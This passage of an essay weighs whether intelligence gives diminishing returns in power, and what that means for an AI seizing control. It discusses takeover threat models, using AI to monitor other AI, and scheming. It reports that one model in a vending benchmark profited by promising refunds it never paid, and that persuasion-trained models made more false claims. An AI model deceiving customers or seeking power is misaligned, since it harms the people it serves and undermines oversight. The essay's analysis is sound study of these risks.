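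They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. Choosing shares to maximize next week's return is also short-term. Choosing a strategy to maximize a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Taking over the world would also be a long-term goal.

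Barak and Edelman point out that humans in a conflict with AI would have AI on their side too, unlike in the chess match people often imagine, where humans play alone and lose. Humans could use short-term AI to write secure software, for example, or to monitor other AIs. The contest would then be between a long-term AI and humans with this help. AI could therefore take over only if long-term AIs were much more powerful than short-term ones in several important areas, an assumption Barak and Edelman reject.

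They illustrate the contest with two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Since both have equally good engineers, the all-AI company can win only if its chief executive has much better strategies.

Barak and Edelman doubt this because the world is unpredictable. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones at forecasting the next few days, but hardly better at forecasting a day several months away. They expect the same of the economy and of any situation in which many people react to one another. To see how quickly the returns diminish, suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, which takes about 20 days. Making the initial data a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by only 20 days.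 Companies and countries don't follow such a neat rule, and Barak and Edelman don't claim that they are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

One reply is that a company can have a good strategy without distant forecasts, by making slightly better decisions every week and adjusting as events unfold. If this added 0.1 percent to its size each week, the company would be about 68 percent larger after ten years than an otherwise identical rival. Barak and Edelman could answer that humans with short-term AI would make equally good weekly decisions. The disagreement then depends on how quickly people can check and approve what their AI recommends.

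The essay also contrasts an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Managers can understand the reason and check whether market share rises. The AI chief executive might pursue a plan that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only once a player has considered an enormous number of possible replies. The owners would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think that sensible boards would refuse, and that unforeseen events would usually make such elaborate plans fail.

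They are also skeptical that superior intelligence would make an AI very good at manipulating people. Anyone who has tried to persuade a dog to give up a bone, they write, knows how little intelligence helps. (It does help with the idea of offering the dog a treat.)

### How training could keep goals short

Barak and Edelman also discuss how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If the reward comes only after many steps, most attempts may fail before the system learns anything useful. For example, if each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems mostly on short tasks.

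Barak and Edelman argue that AI systems trained on short tasks would not reliably develop long-term goals, because training rewards them only for the task at hand. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of human text. A model with the long-term goal of making its own text as predictable as possible could write "blah" again and again. Its first few predictions would be bad, but all the later ones would be easy. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. But Barak and Edelman admit that training on short tasks could still produce long-term goals by accident.

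They also discuss the idea that an AI could keep improving itself until it became unstoppable. If performance depends mainly on the amount of data and computing power, rewriting its own software would bring only limited gains, and the AI would need more hardware to go further.

### What Swedish test scores add

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish draft-test scores that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled as evidence that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence. Chief executives, mayors and members of parliament score lower than doctors but earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

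That standard is far too demanding. The most successful one in 10,000 people average almost four standard deviations above the mean in success, so their ability would average three standard deviations above the mean only if ability and success correlated at about 0.76. Even education correlates with intelligence at only 0.56. Intelligence could be one of the most important causes of successful leadership without meeting this standard.

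The scores are also weak evidence about time horizons. Average scores show who enters an occupation, which depends partly on how schools, employers and voters choose people, but not how much extra ability helps once someone has the job. One of the essay's readers questioned how it classifies jobs, noting that some scientific programs take decades while many companies focus on the next quarter.

The scores of Swedish chief executives are a problem for the argument. Barak and Edelman count decisions that affect more people as longer-range, so their argument implies that larger companies have less need for intelligent chiefs. But the chiefs of larger companies score higher on average. Barak and Edelman include these scores in their table and do not discuss the pattern.

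More direct evidence on leaders is mixed. In the studies that Judge and colleagues combined, intelligence predicted the output of a leader's group at least as well as it usually predicts job performance. But Swedish companies with more able chief executives were slightly less profitable. Barak and Edelman also argue that companies would surely hire smarter chief executives if it helped, given how much they pay them. This assumes that boards can recognize who will do well, which is doubtful if Barak and Edelman are right that even past strategies are hard to judge.

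Human data therefore support a modest version of the claim, that people can lead large organizations without exceptional intelligence. The data don't show that extra intelligence stops helping as plans get longer.

### Barak's later views

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak defended a similar conclusion in a different way. Barak predicted that AI would reach roughly human-level technical ability within two to four years and become superhuman in a growing number of ways, and accepted that people would have no hope against a hostile superintelligence that was the only one in the world.

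Barak still thinks that humanity can survive a hostile superintelligence, provided that others have superintelligence too. Barak's example is North Korea, whose modern weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries also have modern weapons. If people use much more AI for defense than attackers use to cause harm, Barak expects the defenders to keep the advantage.

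This keeps the 2022 essay's idea that an AI's opponents would also have AI. But it makes humans rely on superintelligent defenders, so it matters much more that those defenders do what people intend. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak finds it encouraging that AI models show little scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He also warns that alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions, is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes, and that society is not ready for AI.

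The same post describes exponential growth in AI capabilities, seen most clearly in the evaluation group METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete. This growth weakens Barak and Edelman's point about training, since long tasks have turned out to be less of an obstacle than they suggested. It doesn't refute their 2022 argument, because software is a short-term product in their sense even if writing it takes weeks. Barak does not return to the comparison between AI engineers and AI chief executives in either post.

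### Power that other people grant

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the limit lies entirely outside the mind. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many areas. Patel writes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

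Patel thinks that strategy games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea of power, because they reward clever planning and leave out most of what matters in politics. By this account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate and it gives its president authority. AI companies currently make their systems smarter by making them better at coding, which doesn't give the systems that kind of authority.

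Research on careers partly supports this view, since networking ability and a good reputation go with higher pay. But the income differences that cognitive ability doesn't explain also reflect luck and health, so they don't measure trust or authority. Patel also speculates that extreme power may be even less correlated with intelligence than with height. The opposite seems true among Swedish chief executives, since those at large companies stood out more for cognitive ability than for height.

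Patel's other argument is that intelligent people benefit others, since they cooperate and save more and can build complicated things together. Patel uses this to explain why IQ, as the economist Garett Jones has written, is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with how well countries do. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him.

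The difference between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it seems. Averaging over many people removes most individual luck, which raises correlations even if nobody's intelligence benefits anyone else. Suppose that ability and income correlate at 0.3 among individuals, and that the average ability of groups of 1,000 people has a standard deviation 0.3 times that of individual ability. If all other influences are independent from person to person, average ability and average income correlate at about 0.95 among the groups. Rich countries also have better schools and health care, which can raise test scores. Better evidence for Patel's view would be that an extra IQ point adds more to income when everyone in a country gains it than when one person does.

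Patel concludes that automated companies will beat their competitors in ordinary economic ways, rather than that one AI will outthink everyone else. AI could still become powerful in this way, and people could lose most of their influence if such companies came to control most of the economy. Customers and governments might also willingly give authority to AI systems that had served them well. Patel accepts that AI could seek power, and that software could have the skills and drives of a politician.

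The essay dates from May 2026, so Patel was already writing about AI agents that could do substantial work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano appeared on Patel's podcast in November to warn about how fast AI was advancing, but a guest's warning is not a sign that Patel has changed position. One reader challenged the essay's contrast between a single mind and a company, arguing that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could work together toward the same goals and would then have many of the advantages that Patel attributes to groups.

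## Whether human data say anything about minds far above the human range

Barak and Edelman, LeCun, and Patel all treat the careers of very intelligent people as evidence about AI. A common reply is that humans are too similar to each other for this evidence to be useful. The problem resembles range restriction in a company that hires only high scorers, but here the narrow sample is the whole human species.

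### A small part of a long scale

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that the village idiot and Einstein are close together among all possible minds, because they have the same brain structures and perhaps a few minor genetic differences. People usually picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. In Yudkowsky's drawing, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar scale in *Superintelligence* (2014).

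Biology gives us reasons to expect that much better minds are possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), notes that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited supply of energy restricted the size of the human brain. Yudkowsky adds that evolution shaped it for hunting and for arguing over how to share the meat. Most people, for example, struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

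If AI can be much more intelligent than any human, ability could predict success far better among humans and AIs together than it does among humans alone. Suppose that each standard deviation of ability raises success by 0.2 standard deviations, and that everything else that affects success has a standard deviation of 0.98. Among humans, ability and success then correlate at 0.2. Now imagine a population in which ability varies ten times as much and everything else varies as before. Ability's contribution to success now has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.2, so the correlation is

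2 / √(2² + 0.98²) ≈ 0.90

A weak correlation among humans is therefore compatible with a very strong one across a wider range of minds.

But a strong correlation doesn't imply great power. In this example, a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would, on average, be only two above average in success, at about the 98th percentile. The estimates for Swedish pay give a similar result. If each standard deviation of ability raises pay by 15 percent, ten of them multiply it by about four. Even if the human trend continues in a straight line, an AI would have to be extremely far above us before intelligence alone made it dominant.

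The trend may not continue in a straight line, either. Here are three possible relations between ability and success, all in human standard deviations:

| Ability | Straight line | Flat above +3 | Twice as steep above +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| +10 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| +30 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 11.4 |

Surveys can't tell these apart, because only about one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the mean (+3). Replacing the straight line with either of the other two would change the explained share of variation by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The studies of precocious children reach about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and their results suggest that academic success doesn't level off at +3. There is no comparable evidence for power or great wealth. Even the most able person alive would be only a little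 over six standard deviations above the mean, if ability follows a bell curve that far out.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

The narrow-range argument also led to a prediction about the speed of AI progress. If all humans have nearly the same brain, AI should pass from the least to the most intelligent human level almost at once. Grace (2015) sets out this reasoning in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* but calls it only superficially plausible.

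AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares the prediction with the history of games. Chess programs took about 40 years to improve from a rating of 1300, below average for a club player, to world champion level. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range, and checkers programs took about 40 years to get from respectable amateur level to the top. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes these data as very convincing and looks for ways to reconcile them with Yudkowsky's argument.

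One argument is that similar brains need not perform similarly. Runners' bodies all have nearly the same design, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations could produce large differences in ability, just as a broken part can ruin a good machine. AI Impacts concludes that we can learn little from the variation among humans about how hard it is to build something smarter.

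Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He also pointed out that the change took about five years, less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history.

The time AI takes to cross the human range doesn't show how much room there is above that range, and AI Impacts leaves that question open. There was a lot of room in chess, where the best programs are now rated roughly 800 points above the best human players. The two rating lists are separate, so the gap is approximate, but a gap of 800 points would mean that the human scores about 1 percent against the program. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so this doesn't show that politics or business has as much room.

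### What an IQ of 1000 would mean

People on both sides sometimes talk about an AI with an IQ of 1000 or 10,000. IQ ranks people against each other, so these numbers have no defined meaning. An IQ of 1000 is 60 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 10^784 would score that high, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even if a population that large existed, we could not learn what its top scorer could do from the ranking alone.

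This is a problem for the worked example above, which assumed that ability could vary ten times as much as it does among humans. Nobody has defined a unit that would make "ten times" meaningful outside the human range. The claim that returns to intelligence diminish has the same problem. Suppose that people with IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145 can solve 1, 2, 4 and 8 problems a day. Each step up the IQ scale is larger than the last if intelligence is measured by the number of problems solved, but all the steps are equal if it is measured by the number of doublings. Saying that Einstein is only slightly more intelligent than average but far more productive can therefore describe the same facts as saying that he is vastly more intelligent and proportionally more productive.

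The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and considers "general intelligence" meaningless outside the study of differences between people, though he defends IQ tests for that purpose. In the 2022 exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker compares g, the common factor in test scores, to an overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but this doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can design a supercar by extrapolating the rating. Since the 1970s, computers have been far better than people at some parts of IQ tests, such as remembering strings of digits, but that did not help them drive or cure diseases.

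Hanania, a political writer, suspects that debates about g have led people to imagine one scale that covers animals, humans and machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, also rejects a single scale. It argues that a very capable AI may still fail at tasks that seem obvious to us, and that such failures don't disprove its general intelligence. Likewise, a high IQ test score doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities.

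Pinker's objection is strong against anyone who extrapolates from g, but the possibility of dangerous AI doesn't depend on g. Aaronson asks what happens when machines can do everything important better than we can, and his question makes sense even if no single number summarizes performance across many separate tasks. Pinker replied that even one such task can be very hard, and that AI had succeeded through engineering aimed at specific problems. The second point has become less convincing now that the same language models write software and help solve open mathematical problems.

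### Whether returns must flatten

Some writers expect diminishing returns to intelligence without relying on career data. Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023) quotes Hanania's example of asking how the United States could bring democracy to China. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would improve on 120, because the problem is too hard. He may be right about that problem, but he offers an intuition rather than a measurement, and an AI seeking power could choose easier problems.

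The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball rather than the height of a tower, which can always increase. A ball that is already nearly round can hardly be improved. Chollet defines intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill, and a ratio can have a best possible value. The analogy doesn't show how close humans are to that limit. Chollet accepts that even smart individuals haven't reached it and that machines will have other advantages.

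Computer science has a more exact version of this argument. For some problems, each additional item doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that this ignores other resources and the possibility that small advantages have large effects. A trader who makes 10,000 independent bets of equal size, each with a 51 percent chance of winning, has almost a 98 percent chance of coming out ahead. Diminishing improvements in skill could therefore still decide a contest if the same advantage applies many times.

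### Why careers are a poor guide to AI

Career success may also understate what ability can do, because pay and political office are partly contests for a fixed number of prizes. If every politician in a country became much more able, the country might be better governed, but it would still have only one head of government. Career success reflects how people do against each other, so it can leave out gains that everyone shares. This doesn't fully answer the skeptics, since an AI that tried to take power would also face competitors, some of them with AI of their own.

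People also choose their careers. Swedish doctors score higher on intelligence tests than the chief executives of large companies, and many exceptionally gifted Americans became professors. An AI would work on whatever its owners or its own goals required. But career choice probably explains only part of the pattern, since many able Swedish managers never got to run a large company.

A third difference is that intelligence tests don't measure persuasion, while developers can train AI to persuade by rewarding it when people change their minds. With enough training, an AI might also adapt its explanations to each listener and so avoid Simonton's limit, where followers no longer understand a leader whose intelligence is too far above theirs. Authority is harder to train, because even a very persuasive AI would need people to give it a position or to obey someone who acts on its behalf.

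The largest difference from human minds may be that software can be copied and run fast. A million copies running at ten times human speed could do ten million years of human work in one year. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: a mind like ours that runs much faster, a large group of minds that work together, and a mind that thinks better. Human careers provide some evidence about the third kind but almost none about the first two.

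How useful it is to run many copies of an AI depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Copies of the same AI may also share the same blind spots, so a million of them could all make the same mistake.

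AI might also improve itself. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Very able people can't redesign their own brains, so their careers are no evidence of how much self-improvement would add. That depends on how much an AI could gain without more hardware. Barak and Edelman expect this gain to be small.

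### What groups gain from intelligence

If many copies of an AI work together, the returns to intelligence in human groups may be more relevant than the returns for individuals. Garett Jones, the economist whom Patel cites, argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country's average IQ matters more for a person's income than the person's own IQ. One additional IQ point is associated with about 1 percent higher pay among individuals but about 6 percent higher average income among countries.

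Besides the saving and cooperation that Patel mentions, Jones suggests that able people tend to support policies that help the economy. They can also do work in which one mistake ruins the whole product, where a small difference in reliability has a large effect on the group's output. If a product requires ten steps and workers get each step right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the products are good. At 95 percent per step, only about 60 percent are.

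The national data are much weaker than the individual data. The psychologist Richard Lynn compiled many of the IQ averages, using small or unrepresentative samples for some countries and filling gaps with values from neighboring countries. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and estimated an average of about 82, while Lynn's figure was below 70. International school tests use better samples and also show a strong link with national income. But national wealth can also raise scores, so the sixfold difference probably exaggerates the benefit of living among able people.

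Only some of Jones's reasons would apply to AI. Saving more or voting for better policies wouldn't make copies of an AI richer as a group, but reliable cooperation could give them a large advantage.

### What else limits intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would change little.

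In economics, the marginal return to labor is what one more worker adds. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way and lists five things that can limit its usefulness:

- The outside world has its own speed, since cells grow and people reply no faster for a smarter scientist.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
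- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws and people's habits slow many changes.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

Time spent on experiments can sharply limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose experiments take up 60 percent of a project's time and thinking the other 40 percent. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the project still takes about 60 percent as long as before. If better ideas also halve the number of experiments, it takes about 30 percent as long. Amodei expects this second kind of gain to become more important over time, as greater intelligence makes it possible to work around the other limits. Amodei therefore thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Bacteria's CRISPR system, for instance, had been known for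 about 25 years before scientists turned it into a tool for editing genes.

In a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei doubted that a godlike machine would be much more effective at such problems than 100 million geniuses. But limits on the speed of medical progress don't make AI safe. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. It could divide its work among software design, hacking, research on physical technologies, statecraft and building relationships, and control existing robots or work through people it had never met. His estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it shows that someone can believe in diminishing returns and still take the danger seriously.

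### Tests of AI models

Researchers can also measure directly whether more capable AI models are better at the things that bring money and influence. These tests have so far mostly covered models within or near the human range, so conclusions about minds far above it still require extrapolation.

Training language models with more computing power makes them steadily but only slightly more persuasive. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in computing power shifted people's opinions by about 1.6 more percentage points, so a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points if the trend continued. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive methods led models to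 make more factual claims, but more of those claims were false. These results support the idea that persuasion is partly a separate skill that developers can train.

Negotiation also seems to depend on more than general capability. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over consumer goods and found that stronger models generally got better prices. The same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in about 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached more agreements, while dominant ones tended to claim a larger share of the value. These styles came from the instructions, so models of similar ability could get quite different results.

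Forecasting is closer to Barak and Edelman's argument about long-range plans. ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores predictions by their squared error, so lower is better and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, compared with 0.131 for GPT-4 from 2023 and 0.081 for a group of elite human forecasters. The best models' scores had improved by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match those forecasters around the end of 2026. The steady improvement shows no plateau below the best humans, but it doesn't show how far anyone could surpass them, since some events are unpredictable and most of the scored questions concerned the near future.

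The largest gains have come in simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with an average of about $570, Gemini 3 Pro with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Some of Opus 4.6's profit came from dishonesty, such as promising customers refunds and not paying them.

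Real shops are harder, partly because customers try to take advantage of the AI. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money because the model sold some items below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. Later that year, newer models ran the shop mostly at a profit, though employees could still persuade them to consider bad deals. Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to better tools and to procedures that made the AI check costs before it quoted a price.
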